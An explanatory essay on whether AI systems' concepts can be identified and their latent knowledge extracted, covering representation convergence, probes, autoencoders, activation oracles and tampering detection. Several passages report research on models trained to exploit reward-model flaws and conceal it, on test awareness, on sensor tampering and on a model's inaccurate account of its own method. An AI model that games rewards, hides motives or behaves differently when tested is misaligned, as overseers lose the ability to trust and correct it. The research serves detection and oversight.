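Similarity scores can rise for reasons unrelated to shared concepts. Networks with more numbers in each layer score higher on some measures even when their representations are unrelated. Researchers also often report the best match between any layer of one network and any layer of another, and deeper networks have more pairs of layers that could match by chance. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) corrected for both effects by shuffling the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures. Any similarity that remained had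 to be due to chance, and the paper measured how far the real scores exceeded it.

The correction greatly affected measures that compare the whole arrangement of points. On one of them, the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to image networks fell from 0.86 to 0.45. When similarity was measured by shared nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks are converging on which things are near each other, but not on how far apart they are.

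*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) doubts that even agreement on nearest neighbours shows much. In a collection of about a thousand pictures, there may be only one other car, so an image network and a language model will both pick it. In a collection of millions, the image network might pick a car in the same pose while the language model picks a caption about the same make of car. When the researchers searched for neighbours among 15 million items instead of 1,024, the agreement score between image and language models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of image networks and pairs of language models held up much better, with scores of 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger collections.

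The score stayed stable when the list of neighbours always covered 1% of the collection, however large the collection grew. Image and language networks therefore seem to share broad categories but arrange the things within them differently. Missing detail in the captions explains only part of this difference. Longer captions brought the networks closer together, but the improvement stopped at around 100 to 250 words.

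Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that these studies disagree partly because some of their tests are stricter than others. The ten nearest items among millions are much closer than the ten nearest among a thousand, so a larger collection tests finer distinctions. At least part of the fall that Koepke and colleagues found comes from this change of scale. Gröger and colleagues' correction can also remove a trend because of how it treats the best match across layers. When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers instead, the trend kept its direction, so they leave open whether whole arrangements are converging.

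The quality of the captions matters too. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, tested 21 language models and found that more capable models were still more similar to an image network when the captions were clean and informative. The correlation between similarity and scores on a test of general knowledge was 0.66 with detailed captions written by people and 0.46 with Wikipedia's captions. With the better captions, similarity scores between image and text networks rose above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two networks of the same kind. Skill at mathematics did not correlate significantly with similarity, perhaps because it depends less on knowledge that pictures also contain.

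Together, the tests support a moderate similarity in geometry that is strongest for broad categories, but they provide less evidence about its cause. One critic of the hypothesis points out that the networks all learn from things people chose to photograph, write or measure, so their agreement may reflect a human view of the world rather than the world itself. That would weaken the case that any intelligent system must share our concepts. It would matter less for a system that learns mostly from human data, because we want it to share the human view. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) defends the idea that representations share structure but also rejects the Platonic interpretation of it.

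Similar geometry also doesn't determine what a representation is about. Suppose a child says "dog" when she sees a dog, but also when she sees a distant fox at dusk. She may have the concept of a dog and sometimes make mistakes, or her concept may cover both dogs and distant foxes. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, and according to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), the kind of similarity measure used to support the Platonic hypothesis can't resolve it. Similarly, a network's diamond representation might stand for diamonds or for anything that looks like one on camera.

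### Translation without a dictionary

Some researchers have used the similarity between networks to translate between them. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) worked with networks that turn a passage of text into an embedding, a list of numbers meant to capture its meaning. They trained a translator between two such networks on a million embeddings from each. The embeddings all came from different passages, so the translator was never shown how both networks represented the same passage.

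With no examples of correct translations, they relied on three indirect tests. An embedding translated into the second network's space should look like one the second network could have produced, and an additional network was trained to distinguish translated embeddings from real ones. Translating an embedding back should recover the original. Embeddings that were similar before translation should also be similar afterwards.

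They then tested the translator on new passages of the same type, giving it 8,192 possible matches for each. It ranked the right one first 82 to 100% of the time, depending on the pair of networks. Some of these successes mean little, because three of the networks were built on the same earlier model, and their embeddings matched almost perfectly without translation. But untranslated embeddings from networks built on different models almost never matched, and the translator still did well on those pairs.

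Jha and colleagues' translator needed no labels, which is encouraging for ontology identification because the main argument that the translation remains unsolved is that people can't label the hard cases correctly. If human concepts and an AI system's concepts had similar enough geometry, perhaps someone could match them by their overall shape, including concepts that apply to situations nobody can check.

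But nobody can extract a million embeddings from a person's brain, so researchers would need a stand-in, such as a network trained on human writing, and would have to establish that its concepts matched ours. The translator was also less reliable on unfamiliar text than on everyday questions, which it translated accurately. On medical records, it still matched one pair of networks perfectly, but for another pair it ranked the right record first only 1% of the time.

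### Teaching grandmasters AlphaZero's concepts

DeepMind's program AlphaZero is a better test of whether shared concepts require human data, because it learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. Researchers have nevertheless found human-like chess concepts in its network, which is some evidence for convergence, at least between players of the same game. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts in AlphaZero that people lack.

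They started with positions that a slightly weaker version of AlphaZero would have played differently. In each one, they compared the line of play AlphaZero preferred with lines it had considered and rejected, and looked for a pattern of activations that was stronger in the preferred line. For a concept that AlphaZero was trying to bring about, they solved

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step

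Here v is the list of numbers that represents the concept, and z⁺ and z⁻ are the activations in the preferred and rejected lines. Minimising ‖v‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, keeps the concept simple by making most of those entries zero.

This procedure produced many candidate concepts, most of which Schut and colleagues discarded. They first checked whether each concept could be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right moves in positions where the concept mattered. They trained the earlier version on some of these positions, along with AlphaZero's moves, and tested it on others. This step eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They then dropped 27.1% of the remainder because patterns in AlphaZero's games didn't consistently describe these concepts better than patterns in human games did.

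Four leading grandmasters, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, took part in the final test. Each solved puzzles based on three or four of the concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Reported gain (percentage points) |
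|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 16 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 | 6 |

All four grandmasters improved, but together they gave only 11 more correct answers out of 52. The later puzzles may have been easier. Schut and colleagues also describe no comparison group that studied other positions, so some of the improvement could have come from practice or from getting used to AlphaZero's style in general. But the scoring may have missed some learning, because the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another.

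It's also hard to say how new the concepts were. In one puzzle, White attacks with a bishop to provoke a pawn move, which weakens Black's position enough to make a queen sacrifice work several moves later. Human players already provoke such pawn moves and sacrifice queens, but the way AlphaZero combined the ideas seemed new. One grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles based on this concept before studying it, and two of four afterwards.

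Schut and colleagues suspect that AlphaZero differs from people partly in its priorities. It gives less weight to the value of the pieces and more to space and activity, and it switches readily between the two sides of the board. One grandmaster seemed not to learn such a concept. In a later puzzle, he rejected AlphaZero's pawn advance because he expected Black to keep extra material, whereas AlphaZero gave more weight to the position. The players may have been learning when to apply familiar concepts as much as acquiring new ones.

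The study shows that a system can have useful knowledge that experts lack, and suggests that experts can learn some of it from a few examples. It can't show how much of a system's knowledge people could learn, because the researchers selected concepts that were easy to teach to another network and then taught them to some of the best players in the world. Chess also avoids the central difficulty of the SmartVault, because both players can see the whole board and someone who doubts a move can play on to find out what happens.

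### Unusual cases and values

The evidence for shared concepts is weaker than the evidence for similar geometry, and there is even less evidence that learners agree in unusual cases. None of these experiments compared how networks and people classify deliberately chosen borderline cases. The closest evidence is indirect, but it suggests that agreement about familiar things may not extend very far beyond them. Image and language networks agree less as the distinctions get finer, and the translator between embeddings did worse on medical records than on ordinary questions.

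The experiments also concern pictures, captions, passages of text and chess positions, rather than what people value. AlphaZero's priorities differed from the grandmasters', but both played to win, so they differed in how to reach a shared goal. Huh and colleagues' remark about freedom of speech is closer to the subject of values, but they gave it as an example of something that might not converge and didn't test it.

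The natural latents theorem could apply to values in principle. A woman's tastes affect what she buys every month, so one month's receipts are a good guide to the next month's. To that extent, her tastes resemble the type of coin. But her mistakes also persist. Suppose she buys vegetables every week and throws half of them away. She may enjoy having a full fridge, or she may keep overestimating how often she'll cook. If her receipts would look the same either way, then what she wants isn't redundant, and the theorem guarantees a translation only for the mixture of wants and mistakes that can be inferred from the receipts.

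What she would want after years of careful thought is even harder to recover. It may never affect her shopping, in which case a system could predict all her purchases without representing it.

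## Whether a network's knowledge can be extracted reliably

Even if a network has a concept that matches one of ours, someone has to find it among the activations and confirm that it's the right one. Researchers have tried to do this with real language models since 2022. They usually choose or build a model that has information that doesn't appear in its answers, run an extraction method without giving it the correct answers, and then compare its output with them. This test requires researchers to have the correct answers, which nobody has in the SmartVault cases that matter most.

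### A search for truth without labels

People's labels are the weak point in training a reporter, so Burns and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without them. Their method, contrast-consistent search, turns each question into a pair of statements, one giving the answer "true" and the other "false". A probe reads the network's activations for each statement and outputs a probability, p⁺ for one and p⁻ for the other. Training adjusts the probe to minimise

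(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second term penalises a probe that achieves this by outputting 0.5 every time. A probe that outputs 0.9 and 0.2 scores 0.05, while one that outputs 0.5 and 0.5 scores 0.25.

But the formula doesn't refer to truth, so the main objection to the method is that it may find any prominent feature that separates the two statements. For example, suppose each question comes with the name of a boy, Bob, who has an opinion on every question. Bob accepts one statement in each pair and rejects the other, so a probe that tracks his opinions can reach a perfect score. The method also doesn't determine which end of the probe's scale means "true", so researchers need some labels to decide.

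In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) created 96 "quirky" models by training each of eight language models further on 12 separate sets of questions with two possible answers. Each model learned to answer correctly when the name Alice appeared in the prompt and to make a systematic mistake when the name was Bob. In the addition questions, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. In questions about whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, he only looks for words like "not" and "never".

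The researchers then trained probes on Alice's questions and tested them on Bob's. A probe that had learned to detect the correct answer would still detect it, but one that had learned to predict the model's output would reproduce Bob's mistakes. Both probes would give the same answers on Alice's questions, just as the direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers on videos without tampering.

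Mallen and colleagues scored each probe by its AUROC, which is the chance that it ranks a random true statement above a random false one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. They then calculated how much of the gap between untruthful and truthful answers the probe had closed:

(probe's AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor comes from a probe trained to give Bob's answers, and the ceiling from one trained on correct answers in Alice's contexts. A result near zero would have meant that the probe was no better than relying on Bob's answers.

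The best kind of probe closed 89% of the gap. In a harder test, the probes were trained only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best kind reached an AUROC of about 0.79, closing 75% of the gap between the floor of 0.53 and the ceiling of 0.87. Results varied by subject, and the same kind of probe closed only 40% of the gap on a set of science questions.

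Contrast-consistent search closed 54% of the gap when it learned from Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when it learned from all the questions, including Bob's. The objection would predict this drop, since Bob's opinions had become a second feature for the method to find. Its inventors had also meant it to be used by learning from all the questions.

The ordinary probes' success is encouraging because it shows that correct information can survive in the middle layers of a network that is about to give a wrong answer. But the experiment's design helped the probes, because each model had to be able to compute correct answers in case the next prompt contained Alice. A network that didn't need correct answers for its task might not compute them in a form that a simple probe can read. Mallen and colleagues also knew the answer to every question, including the "hard" ones. They explain that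 they couldn't have measured progress on questions that human experts can't answer.

### The vault as a computer program

In the SmartVault, the network predicts what sensors will show after someone has interfered with them, which involves more than repeating somebody's mistake. Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, recreated this situation in short Python programs. Each program puts a Diamond object in a vault, and then a protector and a robber carry out several actions. The program then measures the greatest shine of anything in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether a printout of the contents includes the word "Diamond". In one example, the robber removes the diamond but the vault still contains a rock that is just as hard, and altered code fakes the other two measurements.

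The researchers trained a small model to predict the measurements, which it did well, and then tried to turn it into a detector of real diamonds. They had 5,000 programs made only from simple actions that never led to tampering, and 20,000 others in which tampering was possible. In 10% of the larger set, all three measurements indicated a diamond that wasn't there. The detection methods didn't have labels for these cases. A method's score was the chance that it ranked a random real diamond above a random fake one, so random guessing would score 0.5. A probe trained on the true labels estimated the best possible score.

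One method uses failed attempts at tampering. If someone fakes the shine but not the hardness, the measurements disagree, which shows that something is wrong. Roger and colleagues trained a probe to recognise the activations in such cases, hoping it would also recognise tampering that fooled all three measurements. They tested this and several other methods on four sets of examples.

| What the model had to judge | Result without true labels |
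|---|---|
| Whether the diamond is still in the vault | Four methods beat the simple baselines |
| Whether an AI in a story really meets its profit target or deceives the auditor | The probe for unsuccessful tampering did best, but fell far short of a nearly perfect ceiling |
| Whether a text met a condition that triggers certain edits | Some methods beat the baselines but stayed well below the ceiling |
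| Whether a function is correct or only passes its tests | No method came much closer to the ceiling than the baselines |

Some simple methods did worse than chance on the stories because they had learned a feature from the trusted examples that pointed towards the fakes in the other examples. This failure is serious because someone without the true labels would have no way to notice it.

The probe for unsuccessful tampering also needs traces of failed attempts. The researchers consider the last two sets less realistic because they contain no clear traces of this kind, but a more capable system might rarely fail and so leave few of them. People could also check all the answers, at least indirectly, because the researchers had written the tampering actions in the vault programs themselves, and the "truth" in the stories was GPT-4's answer to a direct question.

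### Sparse autoencoders and simple probes

To train a probe, someone has to think of a concept and collect examples of it. A sparse autoencoder is supposed to find a network's concepts without this help. It learns a large dictionary of directions d₁, d₂, … and rewrites each list of activations h as

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

where b is a constant and almost all the strengths f are zero. The hope is that each direction stands for one concept. The concepts don't come with names, however. As *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes, a person or another model looks at the inputs that activate a direction most strongly and notes what they have in common.

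In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether these dictionaries were useful for detecting when a user wants help with something harmful. They trained detectors on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on a similar number from different sources, with different tricks for getting past a model's safeguards. They also included prompts that looked harmful but weren't, such as a request to find synonyms for words in a dangerous instruction. If the dictionaries' features were the concepts the network used, a detector built from a few of them should have been less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training prompts, and so done better on the new ones.

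Detectors built on the autoencoder's features did worse than an ordinary linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of all the activations and was nearly perfect even on the new prompts. A detector that used a single feature couldn't fit the training prompts. One that used about 20 features could, but it was distinctly worse than the ordinary probe on the new prompts. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half the difference. Even a probe that used the autoencoder's entire reconstruction of the activations did worse than the ordinary probe, which suggests that the reconstruction had lost relevant information.

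Smith and colleagues couldn't say why. Harmful intent may not be a basic concept in the network, in which case the probe was combining many concepts and the autoencoder was working as intended. Or it may be a basic concept that the autoencoder failed to learn. They gave their work on sparse autoencoders a lower priority but didn't consider the tool useless. For example, it had helped them notice that accidental formatting differences separated their harmful and harmless prompts.

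*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods could match sparse autoencoders even at tasks where the autoencoders had looked promising, such as spotting poor-quality data. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data built from known features, and the autoencoders recovered only 9% of the features.

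Defenders of sparse autoencoders reply that these tests mostly measure the wrong thing. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) accepts that the method may be worse for acting on known concepts, but argues that it is powerful for discovering unknown ones. The distinction is fair, and discovery is more relevant to ontology identification. An ordinary probe for harmful intent can't reveal that a network also tracks something nobody suspected. But defenders still need evidence that autoencoders find the important unknowns, and the 9% figure gives some reason to doubt that they do.

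### Several sets of concepts can fit the same activations

Extraction may be unreliable partly because the problem has no unique solution. In *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, Squires and Ravikumar (2026) note that the same sparse autoencoder can find very different features in the same data when its training starts from different random numbers. They also give a small example of two sets of concepts that fit equally well.

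To put their example in terms of the vault, suppose a network's activations show one of two patterns, U and V, each half the time. One explanation is that the diamond is in the vault 75% of the time and sparkles on two-thirds of those occasions, and that the network shows U when the diamond sparkles and V otherwise. The chance of U is then 3/4 × 2/3, or one half. Another explanation uses the concepts "something sparkles" and "nothing sparkles". Each applies half the time, and the network always shows U for the first and V for the second.

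Both explanations predict exactly the same activations, so no amount of further data of the same kind can decide between them. But when V appears, the report based on the first explanation would be that there is a 50% chance the diamond is there, while the report based on the second would be only that nothing sparkles.

Researchers can restore uniqueness by restricting the kinds of explanation they allow. Squires and Ravikumar prove theorems about which restrictions are enough, and the uniqueness result for atomic features also depends on a restriction of this kind. But these restrictions are assumptions about how the network represents things. If a network doesn't satisfy them, a method may still produce a tidy list of concepts, but not necessarily the ones the network uses.

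### Training a network to answer questions about activations

An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them in English. It is much like the reporter that Christiano and colleagues imagined. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) made oracles from copies of the models they studied. Each question to an oracle contains placeholder words, and the researchers add the studied model's activations to the oracle's own at those positions. They trained the oracles on about a million examples with known answers. Some were questions about a model's instructions, others were yes-or-no questions about a text, and the rest asked the oracle to predict words that came before or after the activations.

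Karvonen and colleagues then gave the oracles questions unlike those in training. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, had trained a model to play the game Taboo by giving hints about a secret word without saying it. The word appeared neither in the prompt nor in the training text. Karvonen and colleagues used 20 such models, each with its own word. Their oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool that looked inside the model. On models that followed a secret instruction, it was right 59% of the time, compared with 52%. But for one of the three kinds of secret they tested, a method that only prompted the model and read its output did better than the oracle.

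An oracle might succeed by reconstructing the text from the activations and then answering from it. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) names this as one reason oracles are hard to evaluate. Karvonen and colleagues therefore trained models on facts about 100 invented people and gave them a prompt that contained only a name. The oracle had to answer questions such as what the person's favourite food was. It was right about 14% of the time on the open models, compared with 5% for a model with no training as an oracle. On Claude Haiku 3.5 it was right 35% of the time.

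These scores show that the oracles found information that wasn't in the prompt, but also that they missed a lot, since the open models answered correctly more than 80% of the time when asked directly. The oracles were often wrong, and they gave answers even when they had little evidence. People could ignore the wrong answers if they already knew the right ones, but an overseer might not know them.

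Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026), in *Split Personality Training*, put the reporter inside the model. They trained a small set of extra parameters that stays switched off while the model answers a user. They then switch it on, and the model reviews its answer in a more candid persona. The review can't influence the original answer, and users never see it.

They tested this on a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to exploit invented flaws in a reward model, a network that scores answers during training. One invented flaw was that the reward model gave higher scores to answers with population figures in brackets. The Llama model had also learned never to admit to exploiting these flaws. Half of the answers in the test exploited a flaw and half did not.

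| Reviewer | Exploitative answers caught | Clean answers passed |
|---|---|---|
| The altered model, without the extra parameters | 0% | 100% |
| The original Llama model, reading only the answers | 46% | 98% |
| The best candid persona | 97% | 95% |

The persona caught twice as many of these answers as the original Llama model, and often named the flaw involved. The original model is the relevant baseline because some of the answers look suspicious to any reader. The persona did almost exactly as well when its training left out every topic related to exploiting rewards, so it hadn't just memorised what such answers look like.

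This is one of the strongest results of its kind, though the researchers trained each version only once. The persona learned from cases in which another AI, Claude Sonnet 4.5, could reliably tell that the model had misbehaved. Claude had the advantage of seeing which prompts had encouraged the misconduct. The people who planted the invented flaws also knew about them, though an ordinary reviewer would not.

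### Turning activations into words and back

All these reporters learned from questions whose answers somebody knew. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a method from Anthropic that needs no such answers. One language model, the verbaliser, turns a list of activations h into a short description z. Another, the reconstructor R, has to recover the activations from the description alone. Training reduces the error

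‖h − R(z)‖²

If the description leaves out something important, the reconstruction suffers. The trained pairs recovered 60 to 80% of the variation in the activations.

The descriptions revealed things that outputs did not. In one test, AI agents investigated a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to please reward models and to hide this motive. With the new tool, agents could discover the motive without seeing the data that caused it. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help. They revealed separate habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the idea that connected them. This counts against the defenders' reply, because the connecting idea was the kind of unknown concept the method is supposed to discover. However, the autoencoder was trained only on general text, where the idea would rarely have appeared.

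*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) had similar success with the Taboo models. When the verbaliser described the difference between a Taboo model's activations and the original model's, it revealed the secret word in most cases. The verbaliser was worse than the best existing methods at detecting models that had become broadly misaligned after training on a narrow kind of bad advice.

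But the descriptions also contain many false statements. For example, when given a passage about Korean history, the verbaliser may name a source that the passage never mentions. According to *how robust are natural language autoencoders*, 64% of the claims by Anthropic's verbaliser for Claude Opus 4.6 about a text's theme were accurate, but only 24% of its claims about details were. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore rely more on themes, and on claims that recur from one word to the next.

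A description can identify a list of activations without describing it correctly, just as a bar code identifies a tin of soup without describing what's inside. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that in one early version, the descriptions picked out the right activations from among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Yet simple probes classified those activations better than the same system did.

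The robustness study tested this on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. Before the main training, the verbaliser and reconstructor learn from descriptions written by Claude, which guesses what a model might attend to in a passage. The researchers ran this step once with Claude's best guesses and once with descriptions they had told Claude to make false. After the main training, the pair that started from best guesses recovered 70% of the variation in the activations, and the pair that started from false descriptions recovered 68%. But 99.3% of the claims in the second pair's descriptions were inaccurate. Even for the first pair, the share of accurate claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during the main training.

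One explanation is that Claude's false descriptions still quoted the last word of the passage correctly, and the reconstructor depends heavily on that word. Another is that Claude's falsehoods varied regularly with the text, so the reconstructor could learn to decode them. The model and dataset were small, so the numbers may not apply to larger systems. But the experiment shows that low reconstruction error is poor evidence that the descriptions are true.

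Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found a milder version of the same problem. They tested whether descriptions revealed facts that a model had apparently inferred but couldn't report, such as the period in which a book was written. Every test score rose early in training, but some, including the one for historical period, later fell while the reconstructions kept improving. Rewarding accurate claims from the beginning made the descriptions vague, so they added that reward only near the end.

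### When a wrong answer is true on another reading

The pair trained on falsehoods had in effect developed a code in which a false sentence about the text carried accurate information about the activations. A reporter trained on people's labels could develop a similar code.

A human simulator can make all of a teacher's answers true by taking "the diamond is in the vault" to mean "a viewer would conclude that the diamond is in the vault". Its answers then match a fact that the network represents. They also don't contradict one another, so they pass a consistency test like that of Burns and colleagues. Training that rewards only statements that are true on some reading therefore doesn't rule out a human simulator.

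Asking more questions helps if the two readings give different answers to some of them. A teacher could ask whether the scale under the diamond reads zero, or whether the thief's bag is heavier. But the reporter can also interpret each of these as a question about what a viewer would conclude. The teacher can distinguish the two readings only by knowing something that the imagined viewer doesn't.

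### Beliefs with no answer key

Asking a model how it reached an answer may not reveal the method it used. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found that one part of the network estimates the sum while another works out its last digit, and the two results combine to give 95. When they asked the model for its method, it described the one children learn at school, which is to add 6 and 9, write down the 5 and carry the 1. The model had learned to explain addition from human explanations, but it had learned to add through training that rewarded correct predictions, and nothing made its explanation match its method.

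In a later case, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer is 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. Descriptions of its activations suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the calculator. Another method confirmed this by finding a feature for numbers ending in 91 that was active while the model was still reading the problem.

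People can check a model's sums but not whether it privately suspects it is being tested, which matters because a model might behave better during tests. The study of unspoken test awareness by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore comes closest to testing knowledge that nobody can verify. They took 50 random words from each of a model's responses and looked for signs of this suspicion in the descriptions of its activations. They found signs in 4% of conversations on ordinary coding work. The rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 standard tests, and in 7 of those 10, the model never mentioned being tested.

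The researchers had no correct answers to compare with, so they changed conditions that should affect the model's suspicion that it was being tested. They compared tests with real use, rewrote test prompts to make them more realistic, and altered the activations along a direction associated with being tested. The method would have failed if the measured rates had stayed the same or moved the wrong way. The rates generally moved as expected, though some of the changes were too small to be sure of.

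This supports using the measure to compare tests, but it doesn't show what any given rate means. In a test where the model had an opportunity to blackmail someone, the method found the suspicion less often than the model openly stated it, probably because few of the sampled words were near the statement. The same approach would also be hard to use for the SmartVault. To see whether a reporter responds to undetectable tampering, people would have to make such tampering more or less likely, which they can't do without understanding it.

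Bazzani and Mossing's tests of hidden inferences are easier to verify. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age, a book's period or an essay writer's native language. For almost every wording of the question, it did better when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text itself. The correct answers were on record, though, and Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen3-8B from the text alone, whereas developers of the most capable model would have no stronger model to use. None of the improvements to the method helped with a question about the model's own reasoning, which was whether a misleading hint had caused its wrong answer. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the activations may contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint.

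It's also possible to look for a model's beliefs in its behaviour. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: whether to test a patient for kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which version of a social science experiment would have the higher result. For each case, they asked for 16 different outputs, including probabilities, decisions and bets. They then inferred a single number z, the model's degree of belief, and used it to predict the outputs they had held back. For a yes-or-no decision, they assumed that

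logit Pr(yes | z) = α + β · logit(z)

where logit(p) is the logarithm of the odds, p/(1 − p), and α and β describe how readily a given question leads to a yes. If a model's answers hadn't fitted together, no single number could have predicted them.

For the most capable models, the number ranked the held-back outputs correctly in roughly 80 to 95% of comparisons, but it did much worse for weaker models. The probabilities that the most capable models stated directly were also fairly good measures of their underlying beliefs. This is some evidence against the worry that a network has no settled answer to report, at least for questions like these.

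But the experiment tests whether a model's answers are consistent, and consistent answers can be dishonest. A human simulator would pass if the person it simulated had consistent beliefs. The cases also had known outcomes, although the method didn't need those outcomes to infer what the model believed.

### Looking for the reasons behind a prediction

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which published the SmartVault problem, has proposed identifying concepts through the reasons for a network's predictions. It illustrated the idea with the Game of Life, a grid of squares that are either alive or dead. At each step, a live square survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead square comes to life if exactly three of its neighbours are alive. The rules don't include gliders, which are patterns of five live squares that travel diagonally across the grid.

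Suppose a network simulates the grid square by square to predict the readings of two sensors. When one sensor fires, the other often fires a little later, because a glider that crosses one tends to then cross the other. A good explanation of this pattern therefore has to pick out gliders in some form. Anyone who could find that explanation would have located gliders in the network's model, without labelled examples or any prior idea of how the network represents them.

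The same idea could help with the SmartVault. In ordinary videos, the camera keeps showing a diamond because the diamond is still there. After undetectable tampering, the network predicts the same picture for a different reason. A detector could raise an alarm whenever the usual reason doesn't explain the prediction, even if nobody understood the new one, so it might catch an attack that used the transistor effect. People would only need to supply ordinary cases, which they can label correctly.

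Mallen and colleagues tested a crude relative of this approach on the quirky models. They recorded the outputs of probes at every layer while the models answered Alice's easy questions, and calculated the mean μ and the covariance Σ, which describes how the outputs vary together. For a new question with outputs x, they measured the distance from normal as

√[ (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) ]

This distance separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with an AUROC of 0.95, although the detector had no examples of Bob's answers. Most attempts to recover the correct answer itself did worse. But the distance only measures whether activations are statistically unusual and doesn't explain any prediction. Bob's name also changes the prompt, and a burglar may not give the detector such an obvious clue.

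A detector based on reasons would have to distinguish harmful anomalies from harmless ones. If the owner moves the diamond to a stronger case, the camera will also show it for a partly new reason. A detector that flags every new reason would be safe but of little use, but one that ignores small differences might miss the burglar.

ARC's proposal also depends on an algorithm that can find explanations inside a large network, and on a way to tell when an explanation is complete enough. ARC had neither when it made the proposal, and much of its later work has been on the mathematics of such explanations. In the Game of Life, people already know about gliders and can recognise them when an explanation picks them out. But a network that predicts the real world may rely on patterns nobody has named, and people would still have to work out what such a pattern was after an explanation picked it out.

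## How much of the translation ordinary training already rewards

Suppose a user asks an AI agent to delete last year's backups but keep her tax records. The agent has to connect her words with the right files. If it deletes the tax records, she will complain or switch to a competitor, and the developer will try to train the mistake out of the next version. So at least part of the translation is a capability, and developers have commercial reasons to train it.

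This counts against any version of the split claim in which capability training doesn't reward the translation at all. A system that knew everything about disks but couldn't tell which files its users meant would be a poor assistant.

Language models also start out with human concepts, because they learn from what people have written. AIXI receives only bits from a webcam, but a network that predicts police reports and insurance claims has to learn how people use the word "stolen".

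But training on text rewards a network for representing what people believe as well as what is true. In a crime novel, a guard may insist that the diamond is safe after the reader has learned that it's a fake. To predict the guard's next line, a network has to keep track of what he believes, and to predict the narrator's, it has to keep track of where the real diamond is. A network trained on such books could have the concepts for both a direct translator and a human simulator, and the books don't determine which of them it will use when it's later trained to answer questions. Text also contains no examples of things nobody has noticed, like the transistor effect in the SmartVault.

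A system's grasp of what users want can also lag behind its other abilities. In November 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what a user wanted. He thought it was very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, which might not match the user's intent. This is one reviewer's impression, though he reports that most of the feedback on the model was negative. This gap fits the split claim. But users noticed it, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would prioritise making its next models nicer to work with.

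How far this pressure extends depends on how answers are checked. A computer can check a formal proof, and a user can see that her tax records are missing. But if a thief steals a diamond, fools every camera and leaves no trace, nobody will know to penalize a report that the diamond is safe.

### Answers that a computer can check

A proof checker is a program that goes through a formal proof line by line and rejects it if any step doesn't follow. A model rewarded only for proofs the checker accepts gets no reward for a proof that only looks right. Testing the code a model writes provides a similar check, as long as the tests are good.

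People still have to supply some of the translation. The checker confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but someone has to check that the statement matches what mathematicians meant. If the statement's definition of a prime number accidentally includes 1, the checker may approve a correct proof of the wrong theorem. Likewise, a program's tests cover only what their writer thought of.

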